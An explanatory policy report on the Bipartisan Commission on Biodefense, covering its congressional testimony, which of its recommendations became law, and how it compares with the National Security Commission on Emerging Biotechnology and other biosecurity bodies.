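# The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and its relations with Congress and other biosecurity bodies

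## What is the Commission, and how does it bring its case to Congress?

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a privately funded group of former American legislators and senior officials. It reviews how well the United States can prevent, detect and respond to biological harm from natural disease, laboratory accidents or attacks. The group began work in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. Its members publish recommendations and try to persuade Congress and the White House to act on them. It is not a government commission and cannot summon witnesses, demand documents or give orders to agencies, and no official has to answer its reports.

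Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, chaired the Commission together until Lieberman died in 2024. Donna Shalala, a former health secretary and congresswoman, now chairs it with Ridge. In her *Statement for the Record* (2025) to a House subcommittee, the executive director, Asha George, named nine commissioners, seven of whom had served in Congress. Two of them, Susan Brooks and Anna Eshoo, had worked together on biodefense legislation as representatives. Ex officio members, mainly scientists, doctors and former officials, provide expertise, and in 2024 a staff of five did the daily work.

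The Commission's other work builds on two reports. The first, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (the 2015 Blueprint), had 33 recommendations and 87 action items, which are specific steps for Congress, the White House or an agency. *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) replaced it and has 36 recommendations and 185 action items.

For most of the Commission's life, the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, was its fiscal sponsor, which means that Hudson managed its money. On 25 September 2025 the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, announced that the Commission would join its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. The Council said the move would extend the Commission's reach to other countries facing biological threats.

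The commissioners collect much of their evidence from invited experts at public meetings. In April 2026 they met in Ann Arbor at the invitation of Fred Upton, a commissioner who once chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support*, one speaker urged Congress to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the main US law on health emergencies. Upton recalled that as chairman he used to bring his committee's health staff to the same campus to learn from researchers while they shaped a major medical research bill. The Commission now seeks this kind of contact with Congress.

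### How Congress divides the work

A federal programme usually needs two kinds of law. An authorization creates or continues the programme and often sets a ceiling on its spending. An appropriation, which Congress passes separately and usually every year, provides the money. The sum can fall well short of the ceiling, and full funding in one year does not guarantee it in the next. For fiscal year 2016, Congress funded the National Animal Health Laboratory Network, a set of laboratories that test livestock for infectious disease, up to its authorized level. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense counted this among the early effects of its report. Nine years later, George was still describing the network as historically underfunded for its mission.

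Each chamber also divides subjects among its committees, and a committee may write bills and question officials only on subjects within its jurisdiction. The Armed Services committees handle military laboratories, for instance, while the House Energy and Commerce Committee handles public health. Biodefense falls under several committees because, by the Commission's count, it involves 15 federal departments, nine independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution. A committee that agrees with the Commission can therefore usually act on only some of its proposals.

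A committee takes evidence in public at hearings. A witness submits a written statement, summarises it aloud in a few minutes, takes questions from members in short turns, and may receive further questions in writing. The chairman picks the subject, and the majority party chooses most of the witnesses. An invitation to testify is valuable to a private group because it puts the group's proposals into an official record and in front of the people who draft bills.

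### The first round, 2015 and 2016

Lieberman and Ridge testified before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 28 October 2015, the day the Commission's first report, the 2015 Blueprint, came out. Its first recommendation was to put the Vice President in charge of biodefense. By late January 2016 the two men had met Vice President Joe Biden, together with the committee's chairman, Ron Johnson, and its senior Democrat, Tom Carper. Staff from Biden's office and the National Security Council then held a follow-up meeting with the Commission's staff. Few private groups get this much access with a first report, and Lieberman and Ridge probably owed it as much to who they were as to their testimony.

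On 3 November 2015 the pair appeared before the House Committee on Homeland Security, which was examining how vulnerable the country was to terrorism. In February 2016 one of that committee's subcommittees held an industry roundtable on detection equipment and two hearings, one on the Department of Homeland Security's programmes for detecting biological agents and one on defending food and agriculture. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel, which had an interest in claiming influence, credited its report with inspiring the series. The subcommittee already oversaw the department's detection work, so the report may have affected the timing more than the choice of subject.

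On 3 February 2016, Kenneth Wainstein, a commissioner and former homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush, told the House Armed Services Committee that the Vice President should lead biodefense, with a council of the responsible agencies under him (*Outside Views on Biodefense for the Department of Defense*, 2016). He said their first step should be to write one national strategy to replace a patchwork of plans and directives. He also wanted Congress to raise the level and intensity of its oversight.

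Gerald Parker, an ex officio member and former commander of the Army's infectious disease institute, focused on the military's own problems. The Dugway laboratory had mistakenly sent live anthrax spores to other laboratories over a long period, even though its staff had followed the protocols. Parker explained that scientists did not fully understand how to inactivate the spores and that no standard procedure existed. He asked the Defense Department to clarify what support it would give civilian authorities after a domestic biological attack, and to update its biodefense doctrine.

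The subcommittee was due to question the Defense Department the following week about its programmes for fiscal year 2017, and its chairman, Joe Wilson, said the Commission's findings would be an important part of that review. Eight days later he cited the Commission in a speech on the House floor. In December 2016 Congress required a national biodefense strategy in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law that the Armed Services committees write. Of all the requests in these early hearings, this one became law most directly, although the Commission was also pressing for the strategy in several other places at the time. The request about the Vice President failed. The Commission acknowledged in *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) that the idea appealed to neither the Obama nor the Trump administration.

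Wilson also asked how the intelligence agencies could produce better estimates of the threat. Wainstein replied that the Commission had worked without a classified briefing and knew only the general state of intelligence. He could suggest only that the agencies would do better as part of a centrally coordinated effort.

On 12 February 2016, Shalala and James Greenwood testified for the Commission before the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which Greenwood had chaired when he was in Congress. *The New York Times* cited Shalala's testimony on hospital preparedness in an article on whether health care providers could afford to prepare for disasters. A month later Upton, then chairman of the full committee, cited the Commission in a newspaper article about the Zika virus. He became a commissioner after he left Congress.

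### Tracing the origins of outbreaks, 2023

The Commission returned to the same subcommittee on 1 February 2023, this time represented by George, for a hearing on how to investigate the origins of pandemics. The chairman, Morgan Griffith, said he believed that the circumstantial evidence favoured a research-related origin for COVID-19. The senior Democrat, Kathy Castor, complained that the majority had called the hearing at short notice and accused other Republican chairmen of a witch hunt. Both nonetheless wanted to discuss future outbreaks. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Challenges and Opportunities to Investigating the Origins of Pandemics* (2024) records a fairly technical discussion centred on a report from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. Two of the five witnesses, George and Parker, had ties to the Commission. Parker was by then at Texas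 A&M University.

George's *Statement for the Record* (2023) focused on attribution, which she defined as identifying the agent behind an outbreak, where it came from and, if there was an attack or an accidental release, who might have made or spread it. Early in an outbreak, leaders may not know whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate. Yet their decisions could include sanctions or war, and US strategy for deterring biological attack leaves open a nuclear response. George complained that nobody was in charge of attribution and no structure existed to direct it. The State, Defense and Justice departments each had some responsibility for it, while police, public health officials and intelligence analysts investigated in different ways and had different rules on sharing what they found.

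She said that the Department of Homeland Security houses the national laboratory for biological forensics, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, but that the FBI is its only user. Other agencies go through the FBI.

George first asked Congress to require an interagency working group to design a national attribution system, with defined roles and milestones for settling disputed evidence. Her second request concerned the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens and toxins. She argued that the list was losing its value because advances in synthetic biology could let someone turn a harmless, unlisted microbe into a dangerous one, and locking up existing stocks does little to prevent that. The programme also did not cover non-living compounds that could serve as weapons, while its rules burdened useful research and veterinary diagnostics. She wanted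 a federal advisory board on biosecurity to review the programme, followed by a complete overhaul.

The rest of the statement contains 16 further proposals from an earlier Commission report. Eleven of them cite the existing statute that Congress should amend, and several also include a deadline. For genetic sequencing, for example, George named the act to change, the four cabinet secretaries who should write a plan, and the deadline for delivering it. Legislative staff could turn such a proposal into a bill with little extra research.

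The hearing probably did not change minds. Griffith, the chairman, had already said in his opening remarks that the government lacked a coordinated plan for investigating origins, and George's testimony supported that view. The Commission had recommended an attribution system in 2015 and again in 2021. In May 2024, fifteen months after George testified, it was still reporting that the country had no coordinated system with clear lines of decision-making.

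### Agroterrorism, 2025

George next testified for the Commission before the House Homeland Security subcommittee on emergency management and technology, on 16 September 2025. The subject was agroterrorism, the deliberate use of disease or other means against crops, livestock or the food supply. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism* (2026), the other three witnesses came from universities with agricultural or veterinary expertise.

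Her main argument was that federal protection of animals and plants lags far behind protection of people. She cited figures from the budget crosscut, a White House tally of biodefense spending across the government that the Commission had recommended. In fiscal year 2022, the Department of Agriculture spent $700 million on biodefense, while the Department of Health and Human Services spent $8.4 billion. The gap in emergency stockpiles was proportionally wider. In fiscal year 2025, the veterinary stockpile received $6.5 million and its human counterpart $980 million. For comparison, George cited an estimate that African swine fever could cost the American pork industry $15 billion in its first two years in the country, and perhaps $50 billion over the longer term.

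Much of the rest of the statement dealt with programmes this committee oversees. BioWatch, a network of air samplers in about 35 metropolitan areas, dates from 2003 and still uses its original technology. Workers collect samples by hand at least once every 24 hours, and laboratories test them for five agents. George told the subcommittee that the equipment barely functions and that hospital admissions would reveal an attack long before BioWatch confirmed one. The department was spending more than $80 million a year on BioWatch and had cancelled the troubled replacement project in 2024 after seven years.

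The administration wanted to close the office that ran BioWatch and move its programmes elsewhere in the department. George did not object, but she formally asked Congress to require in return a yearly report on the department's biodefense policies, programmes and spending. She added that the department should already be gathering much of this information for the crosscut. The request was modest and well timed, since members could attach it to a reorganisation already under discussion.

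George also tailors her introductions to the committee she is addressing. In 2023 she reminded Energy and Commerce members that Upton had long helped lead their committee and that Greenwood had chaired their subcommittee. In 2025 she pointed out that Brooks had served on the Homeland Security Committee.

The subcommittee held a second hearing on 11 February 2026, which the House Homeland Security Committee's *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism, Part II* (2026) describes as an assessment of federal efforts. This time the witnesses included officials from Customs and Border Protection and the Department of Agriculture. A House Science subcommittee held a hearing on biosecurity on 16 September 2026, for which the House Science Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* lists three witnesses, from the American Enterprise Institute, the Hoover Institution and Johns Hopkins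 University. None represented the Commission, which has to compete with other outside groups for invitations to testify.

### What the Commission thinks is wrong with Congress

The commissioners also criticize Congress. They think oversight of biodefense is scattered among too many committees and tends to come after a disaster. The 2024 Blueprint opens with a fictional speech on this theme, in which the chair of a joint congressional inquiry addresses colleagues nine weeks after an attack with a modified Nipah virus. The attack has killed at least 280,000 Americans, and the chair admits that committee leaders throughout Congress failed in their duty.

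The Commission says that 32 committees have jurisdiction over biodefense, but its own table lists 33.

Recommendation 4 of the 2024 Blueprint, which calls for a clear congressional agenda, has four main parts:

- a working group with members from both chambers;
- classified briefings on the biological threat every year;
- subcommittees devoted to biodefense;
- budgets that match what Congress has authorized.

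The first two would give members from different committees a shared understanding of the threat before an emergency. The last addresses the gap between promised and actual funding. The subcommittees are the weak point because they could add to the already large number of panels involved unless congressional leaders limited them to a few committees.

Congress is unlikely to take the simpler course of giving one committee in each chamber jurisdiction over all of biodefense. In *Proposed Congressional Hearings on the Recommendations of the 2024 National Blueprint* (2024), the Commission observes that most committees will not give up their jurisdiction, and it compares biodefense with homeland security, where 88 committees and subcommittees have some jurisdiction. Recommendation 4 therefore leaves the existing committees in place and relies on party leaders to make them cooperate.

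Congress appears to have adopted none of it. In September 2025 George told the House subcommittee about two ideas from the 2024 Blueprint that had become law through the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. One requires further reviews of the Defense Department's biodefense posture, and the other changes the standing of one of its assistant secretaries. Neither changes how Congress organises itself. Such a reform would require chairmen to share influence over a subject that rarely wins them votes, and an outside group has little to offer them in return.

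### A ready-made hearing for every recommendation

The Commission's more practical answer is the handbook that contains the remark about jurisdiction, published in May 2024, a month after the new Blueprint. It proposes a hearing for each of the 36 recommendations, including one on artificial intelligence and the life sciences. For each hearing, it gives a topic, the committees that could hold it, suggested witnesses and questions for them. The 2015 Blueprint had already proposed oversight hearings in an appendix, but the handbook is a separate publication that staff can use on its own.

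The entry on budgets, for example, suggests calling the director of the White House budget office and the head of the Government Accountability Office as witnesses. Members would ask how departments decided which programmes to count as biodefense in the crosscut, and whether the results had changed anyone's plans. In the same entry, the Commission says the figures had yet to inform spending decisions. The Commission lists ten suitable committees for attribution, five in each chamber, which helps explain why the proposal has moved so slowly. It suggests its own co-chairs as witnesses for Recommendation 4.

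Most of the proposed witnesses are serving officials, whom a committee can call to testify in public and, if necessary, subpoena. The Commission has no such power, and a cabinet secretary may not answer a letter from George. The hearings that help the Commission most may therefore be ones where nobody from the Commission speaks, such as Wilson's session with the Defense Department in 2016. It is difficult to establish whether any chairman has yet called a hearing because of the handbook, since committees seldom explain where an idea came from.

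BioWatch shows the limits of this method. Parker told House members in February 2016 that a number of experts thought the system was insufficient. In 2025, George told the Homeland Security subcommittee that the department was no closer to a better national system than when she had testified there in 2019. Members had heard the criticism for almost a decade, but Congress kept funding BioWatch. George explained in her 2025 statement that Congress will not end the programme until a replacement is in place. The Commission had therefore stopped waiting for members to change their minds, and in 2021 it published a plan for adding better detectors to the existing programme while the search for a replacement continued.

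## Which of its recommendations became law, and which stalled?

The government has started on many of the Commission's recommendations and finished few. In March 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reviewed the 87 action items in its 2015 Blueprint, all of which it had thought could be completed within five years. It found that the government had completed three, taken some action on 56 and taken none on 22. The government had addressed the other six only through emergency measures against COVID-19, which it might drop after the pandemic.

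The Commission graded progress on its own proposals, and not very consistently. "Partial action" covers some real progress, such as the Department of Agriculture's work on a rule that would require veterinarians, farmers and laboratories to report certain animal diseases. The department published a draft framework in 2016 and a proposed rule in 2020. But the Commission gave the same grade to its request that the Federal Emergency Management Agency help set policy on cleaning up after a biological attack, even though it wrote that it saw no indication of the agency's involvement. It was harsher about its proposal that cabinet departments rank emerging diseases by the threat they pose, recording "inaction" even though the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had applied a ranking tool to the United States in 2017. The figure of 56 is therefore rough, and the low number of completed items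 is a better guide to progress.

### The national strategy

The Commission's best-known success is the National Biodefense Strategy. The 2015 Blueprint recommended that the Vice President direct the strategy's development and that Congress have the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compare the money and staff available with what the strategy would require. Members of Congress introduced bills on the subject in 2016, and that December the requirement became law as section 1086 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2017. Congress ordered both the strategy and the GAO comparison, but it left out the Vice President and assigned the strategy to the departments of Defense, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and Agriculture, along with other agencies that had a role.

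The Trump administration issued the Strategy in September 2018. A presidential memorandum issued the same day created a steering committee under the Secretary of Health and Human Services and required departments to report their biodefense programmes to it every year. The plan for carrying out the Strategy described goals but did not assign responsibility for them or set deadlines, and the administration never released the more detailed proposal it had scheduled for late 2019. The first yearly assessment of federal programmes was due in June 2019 but did not reach the White House until December 2020, too late to help with the pandemic.

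GAO published its review on 19 February 2020. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's summary, the auditors thought the structure promising but found that nobody had central authority over the departments' policies and budgets. The auditors did not carry out the comparison of resources that Congress had ordered. The Commission graded the Strategy as only partly complete, mainly because of the weak plan.

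Congress stepped in again with the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, which required the departments to add roles, responsibilities and short-, medium- and long-term goals to the Strategy. The Biden administration issued a revised Strategy in 2022. That version was still current in September 2026, when *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, an article from the Commission's new host, the Atlantic Council, urged the White House to update it.

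### Why the NDAA is useful

Most bills never reach a vote, but Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than six decades, and leaders of both parties expect to pass the next one. A member with a small biodefense proposal can attach it to the NDAA instead of finding time for a separate bill in each chamber. It helps if the proposal costs little and takes no power from another committee, as with an order to write a strategy or a report. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created through the NDAA, has used the same route for its own proposals.

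Congress has also used the NDAA to protect an existing laboratory. The President's budget request for fiscal year 2018 proposed closing the federal biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, which includes the national forensic centre. Congress refused, and in that year's NDAA it required a report on the laboratory's work and users, and a transition plan in case it did close. The Commission had wanted Congress to put the FBI in charge of the forensic centre. In September 2018 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security reached a compromise without a new law. They agreed to share the costs, with the FBI running the centre day to day and the department maintaining the building.

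The NDAA is an authorization, however, so a provision in it provides no money. It is also poorly suited to changes in health law, which other committees handle. In 2021 the Commission proposed an annual Biodefense Authorization Act. Without one, the Commission has to fit each proposal into whatever bill is likely to pass.

### The budget crosscut

The 2015 Blueprint also asked the White House to find out what the government was spending on biodefense. Every department would list its programmes and the parts of the national strategy each one served, along with past spending and future needs. The Office of Management and Budget would then look for gaps and overlaps and use the results to guide the next year's budget requests.

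The presidential memorandum of 2018 addressed the first half by creating the yearly call for data, one of the three items that the Commission marked as completed. The analysis took longer. Congress asked the budget office for a crosscut in February 2019 and again for fiscal year 2020, both times in reports accompanying its spending laws. Agencies usually follow such instructions but are not legally required to, and by January 2021 the office had not published a crosscut. Congress then made the crosscut a permanent legal duty in section 363 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021.

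The first tally appeared in January 2023, more than seven years after the Blueprint. It showed about $12 billion of spending across 16 departments and agencies in fiscal year 2022. George later used its figures on health and agriculture in her testimony on agroterrorism.

The Commission nonetheless found that the crosscut was not detailed enough to guide spending. Totals can show that one department spends far more than another, but a budget official also needs to know whether two programmes do the same job and whether any part of the strategy has no programme. The totals also depend on what each department chooses to count. A hospital grant may help in both an anthrax attack and a bad flu season, so officials could reasonably count all, half or none of it as biodefense.

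Better accounting has not brought steadier funding. The Blueprint asked for multi-year budgets, partly because companies hesitate to develop a vaccine when the government is the only buyer and may not have the funds next year. In 2021 the Commission recorded no action on this. Congress still funded most biodefense one year at a time and passed large emergency bills when an outbreak came. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in the first year of President Trump's second term. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that finding and adds that the administration has proposed further cuts.

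### The Vice President and the pandemic office

The Commission proposed putting the Vice President in charge of biodefense, with the power to review and direct the departments' biodefense budgets. It reasoned that one department cannot give orders to another, but a Vice President works in the White House and can speak for the President. The 2018 steering committee seemed to confirm this, since the health secretary could not make other departments attend its meetings or hand over information.

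Three administrations rejected the proposal to put the Vice President in charge of biodefense. The Obama administration considered it but instead restored a directorate for biodefense and global health in the National Security Council (NSC), the President's staff for security policy. The first Trump administration abolished that directorate. On 26 February 2020 President Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the COVID-19 response, but not of biodefense in general. The Commission classified Pence's appointment as "crisis action", which is generous because the proposal was meant to put someone in charge before a crisis. President Biden brought the NSC directorate back without giving Vice President Kamala Harris a role in it.

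A Vice President has only the duties the President assigns, and a President may not want to give a standing job of this size to someone chosen for other reasons. The budget power would also have taken over some of the work of the Office of Management and Budget. The Commission made a strong case that authority was needed but a weaker one for why any President would want to arrange it this way.

By 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense accepted that the NSC might be the second-best place for biodefense leadership. It proposed a deputy national security advisor for biodefense, overseen by the Vice President. The Atlantic Council article of September 2026, which also endorses the 2024 Blueprint, recommends putting the national security advisor in charge and does not mention the Vice President. The Commission had objected to that arrangement in 2021, arguing that the national security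 advisor has too much else to do. The objection is stronger now because Marco Rubio holds the post and is also Secretary of State.

In December 2022, Congress instead created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy inside the White House, separate from the National Security Council. The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024. All of them had left by the end of June 2025, according to Think Global Health, although the law still required the President to maintain the office.

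The senior White House official on biodefense in early 2025 was Gerald Parker, who had testified for the Commission in 2016. Some news reports described him as head of the pandemic office, but according to Think Global Health, that appointment never went through and he ran the biosecurity directorate at the National Security Council. He was a well-placed ally for the Commission, but the staff around him shrank. He resigned in July 2025.

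In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration revived the office with one official, Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department. It also appointed an epidemiologist, Rachel Idowu, to the NSC. In NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, a former official said that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". The White House replied that the NSC and two other councils were handling pandemic preparedness together.

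Moving the work into the NSC can reasonably be defended. The Atlantic Council article says that a separate office had divided pandemic planning from the rest of biodefense, and it warns against treating every reorganisation as a decline, though it still calls for more staff. The Biden White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of its term. At times since then, nobody at the White House has worked only on biosecurity. Congress can require an office by law, but it has little power to make a President staff it.

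### The preparedness law that lapsed

The NDAA has included the Commission's ideas on strategy and budgets. The obvious law for its ideas on hospitals, vaccines and disease surveillance is the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA). Congress passed it in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina exposed weaknesses that the reforms following the September 2001 attacks had not fixed. The law combined earlier reforms into one framework and created the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, according to *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) from ASPR, the federal agency that leads the health response to emergencies. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which helps companies turn promising research into medical countermeasures (the vaccines, drugs and tests needed in an emergency). Congress renewed PAHPA in 2013 and 2019.

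Three parts of the 2019 renewal resemble recommendations in the 2015 Blueprint. Congress gave a legal basis to the group of agencies that decides which countermeasures to develop. It required the National Health Security Strategy to deal with diseases that pass between animals and people. And it told the health department to set standards for disease surveillance and hold a public meeting with state, local and outside experts.

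In places, the law only loosely resembles the Commission's recommendations. The countermeasures group had existed since 2006, according to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026), so Congress was confirming an arrangement that already worked to some degree. On surveillance, the Commission had wanted a standing committee at the Department of Homeland Security with states and cities as equal partners, which is much more than one public meeting at another department.

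PAHPA's main authorities expired on 30 September 2023. The Senate health committee had approved a renewal in July with bipartisan support. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee passed two bills on party lines, and the American Hospital Association reported that Democrats objected because the bills did nothing about drug shortages. No one opposed the core programmes, but the renewal failed to pass amid disagreement over what else to include in a bill that had looked likely to become law.

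The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security led much of the public campaign for renewal. Its director, Tom Inglesby, made the case to a House subcommittee in May 2023. That November the Center organised a letter asking the leaders of both chambers for a full five-year renewal before the end of the year (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *More than 100 stakeholder groups call on US Congress leadership*, 2023). More than 110 organisations joined a similar appeal in November 2024.

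Renewal came close the following month, when negotiators included it in a bipartisan health package attached to a government funding bill. The package fell apart, as Reiling (2026) recounts for the Global Health Technologies Coalition, an alliance of non-profit groups. Congress then extended a few of the authorities to September 2025. The agencies have kept operating because separate spending laws fund them, but some of their powers have depended on a series of short extensions. The rules also still date from before COVID-19.

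The Commission was less prominent in this campaign, though one of its members, the former Senate majority leader Tom Daschle, argued for renewal in 2023. In *We know firsthand*, he and Frist recalled the anthrax letters of 2001, one of which was addressed to Daschle's office, and urged Congress to keep side issues out of the bill. Daschle signed the article as a co-founder of the Bipartisan Policy Center, another Washington think tank. At the Ann Arbor meeting in 2026, the call for renewal came from an invited speaker.

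Several of the Commission's 2021 proposals would amend the Public Health Service Act, as the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) did. They include a permanent regional system of hospitals for biological emergencies and a plan to speed promising countermeasures through development. A PAHPA renewal is the natural place for them, but Congress has not passed one since 2019.

On 24 November 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new renewal bill. Its new name, the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act, keeps the old initials. According to *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would renew support for state health departments and hospitals and strengthen the national stockpile. It has sponsors from both parties, unlike the House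 bills of 2023, but it will have to start again if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Assigning credit

A law that matches an earlier recommendation may not have resulted from it, and the dates sometimes cast doubt on the connection. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense listed as one of its effects that the President and Congress had doubled the Project BioShield fund, which buys countermeasures for the stockpile, for fiscal year 2016. That fiscal year began on 1 October 2015, four weeks before the Blueprint came out, and the President had sent Congress his budget request months earlier. The panel could have helped defend the increase in the final negotiations, but it can hardly have initiated it.

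Personal ties are just as hard to interpret. On 12 January 2016 Representatives Susan Brooks, a Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, cited the panel in a letter asking colleagues to support their Strengthening Public Health Emergency Response Act. Three weeks later Brooks met Wainstein to discuss oversight and possible legislation. She and Eshoo later worked on the PAHPA renewal that became law in 2019. Both became commissioners sometime between March 2021 and September 2025.

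The two legislators introduced their bill in the summer of 2015, before the Blueprint came out, so the panel did not persuade them to write it. The report gave them a respected source to quote, and the Commission later recruited both of them, who already agreed with it. This helped both sides, since a bill needs outside support and the Commission needs people who know how to pass one.

The national strategy is stronger evidence of the Commission's influence, though not conclusive. GAO had called for a more strategic approach to biodefense several years before the Blueprint, so the general idea was not new to Congress. But after years of not acting, Congress ordered a strategy within 14 months of the Blueprint. By the Commission's account, the law also included the Blueprint's unusual request for GAO to compare resources with the strategy's requirements, which suggests influence more strongly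 than a shared goal would. Congress might well have ordered a strategy eventually without the Commission, but probably not in 2016.

The budget crosscut may be the Commission's clearest achievement. The idea is dull and technical and has no obvious constituency, but the Commission kept pressing for it and published a separate report on budget reform in 2018. Congress first requested a crosscut in February 2019.

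## How does it compare and work with the other main biosecurity bodies?

The Commission is easy to confuse with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to study what biotechnology means for national security. NSCEB is part of the legislative branch, and its members include sitting legislators. Congress also often gets advice on biological threats from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research centre, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit whose biological programme is called NTI | bio.

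| | The Commission | NSCEB | Center for Health Security | NTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Private panel, 2014 | Act of Congress, NDAA for fiscal year 2022 | Johns Hopkins University, 1998 | Ted Turner and Sam Nunn, 2001 |
| People | Former legislators and officials | Four sitting legislators, seven others | Researchers | Policy and technical staff |
| Money | Foundations, companies, universities | Federal government | Foundations and government grants | Foundations, private donors, some governments |
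| Subject | US defence against disease and attack | Biotechnology and competition with China | Epidemics and other health emergencies | Nuclear and biological threats worldwide |
| Main audience | Congress and the White House | Congress and the President | Officials and health professionals | Governments, companies and international bodies |
| Main products | Blueprints, public meetings, testimony | One large report, draft bills | Studies, exercises, testimony, joint letters | International projects, new institutions, testimony |

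### A commission inside Congress

The founding law, which appears in full in NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), provides for 12 members. The chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services committees choose eight, half from Congress and half from outside. Party leaders choose the other four. The legislators who write the NDAA therefore chose most of the commission's members, who would then send them proposals for it.

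NSCEB now has 11 commissioners. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, chairs the commission, and the other legislators are Senator Alex Padilla and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. The members from outside Congress include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon comptroller.

The law also gives NSCEB help that a private group cannot demand. Federal departments must supply information when its chair asks, the Defense Department may provide staff and money, and congressional security offices must process its clearances quickly. The Commission wrote its 2015 Blueprint without a classified briefing. But the law does not let NSCEB subpoena anyone, so, like the Commission, it depends on persuasion.

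NSCEB published its main report on 8 April 2025, with 49 recommendations to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), NSCEB warned that the United States may permanently fall behind China unless it acts within three years. NSCEB wants at least $15 billion of federal investment over five years, a biotechnology coordination office in the White House, simpler regulation, and limits on China's access to American biological data.

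The Commission's 2024 Blueprint is mostly about preventing and responding to disease in people, animals and crops. Safety is the reason the Commission exists, but it is only a small part of NSCEB's plan for winning an industrial race. NSCEB also recommends better biosafety and biosecurity tools, and common standards against misuse that the United States would develop with other countries, including China "where prudent".

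### How NSCEB has fared in Congress

As sitting legislators, Bice and Khanna could introduce the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would create the White House office, the day after the report came out. The Commission has to find a willing member of Congress before it can get a bill introduced. But their bill ran into the same divided jurisdiction that slows the Commission's proposals, because the House sent it to five committees (U.S. House of Representatives, *H. R. 2756*, 2025). The Lobby's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* lists a March 2026 committee hearing as the latest step for the Senate version.

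NSCEB did much better with the NDAA. *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024), from NSCEB itself, reports that Congress adopted some of its early proposals in the law for fiscal year 2025. A larger package followed in the law for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025. The law firm Goodwin's alert *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE* (2025) traces that law's defence biotechnology provisions to the April report. Among other things, they require the Pentagon to set up a Biotechnology Management Office.

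The number of NSCEB proposals in that law is probably in the high teens. With Honor, which campaigned for the package, counts 17 provisions that it supported, though some may not have come from NSCEB. NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026) counts 21 provisions signed into law by 1 January 2026, but doesn't say how many were in the NDAA. By August, NSCEB (2026) had raised its total to 26 provisions, which reflect 25 recommendations "either in full or in part".

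Some of these provisions are modest. McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) notes that the new Pentagon office has to rely on existing research money. The same NDAA restricts federal dealings with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, a policy NSCEB had supported since 2024. In the trade publication BioCentury, *Defense bill's China, biotech research provisions likely to have limited impact* (2025) predicted that neither those restrictions nor the measures to commercialise Pentagon research would have much effect.

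NSCEB and the Commission count their results differently. NSCEB counts a provision once the President signs it, even if it contains only part of a recommendation. The Commission counted an action item as complete only when the government had finished the work. This makes it hard to compare NSCEB's results with the Commission's three completed items out of 87, although NSCEB's look far better. Their speed is easier to compare. The Commission's national strategy became law 14 months after the 2015 Blueprint, while NSCEB had a whole package of provisions in the NDAA eight months after its report.

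NSCEB's official status probably accounts for much of the difference, above all its ties to the Armed Services committees. Its subject also helped, since members of both parties want to compete with China. Many of its requests are also modest. NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) lists seven items from the Senate committee's version of the next NDAA, and five are requests for a review, a report or a briefing.

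NSCEB also has public funding to build support outside Washington. By August 2026, its commissioners and staff had taken a roadshow to 27 states, and more than 500 organisations had taken part. On the New Mexico trip, they took congressional staff from both parties and both chambers to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Commission also holds public meetings outside Washington, including in Ann Arbor, but on a much smaller scale.

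NSCEB's drawback as a statutory commission is that it is temporary. It was still publishing in November 2026, but its legal authority expires on 31 December. In the September newsletter, its executive director, Caitlin Frazer, asked supporters to each think of one new action they could take in 2027. The Commission has no end date, which matters for slow work such as the budget crosscut, because a body with NSCEB's lifespan would have closed long before the first figures appeared.

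### The Center for Health Security

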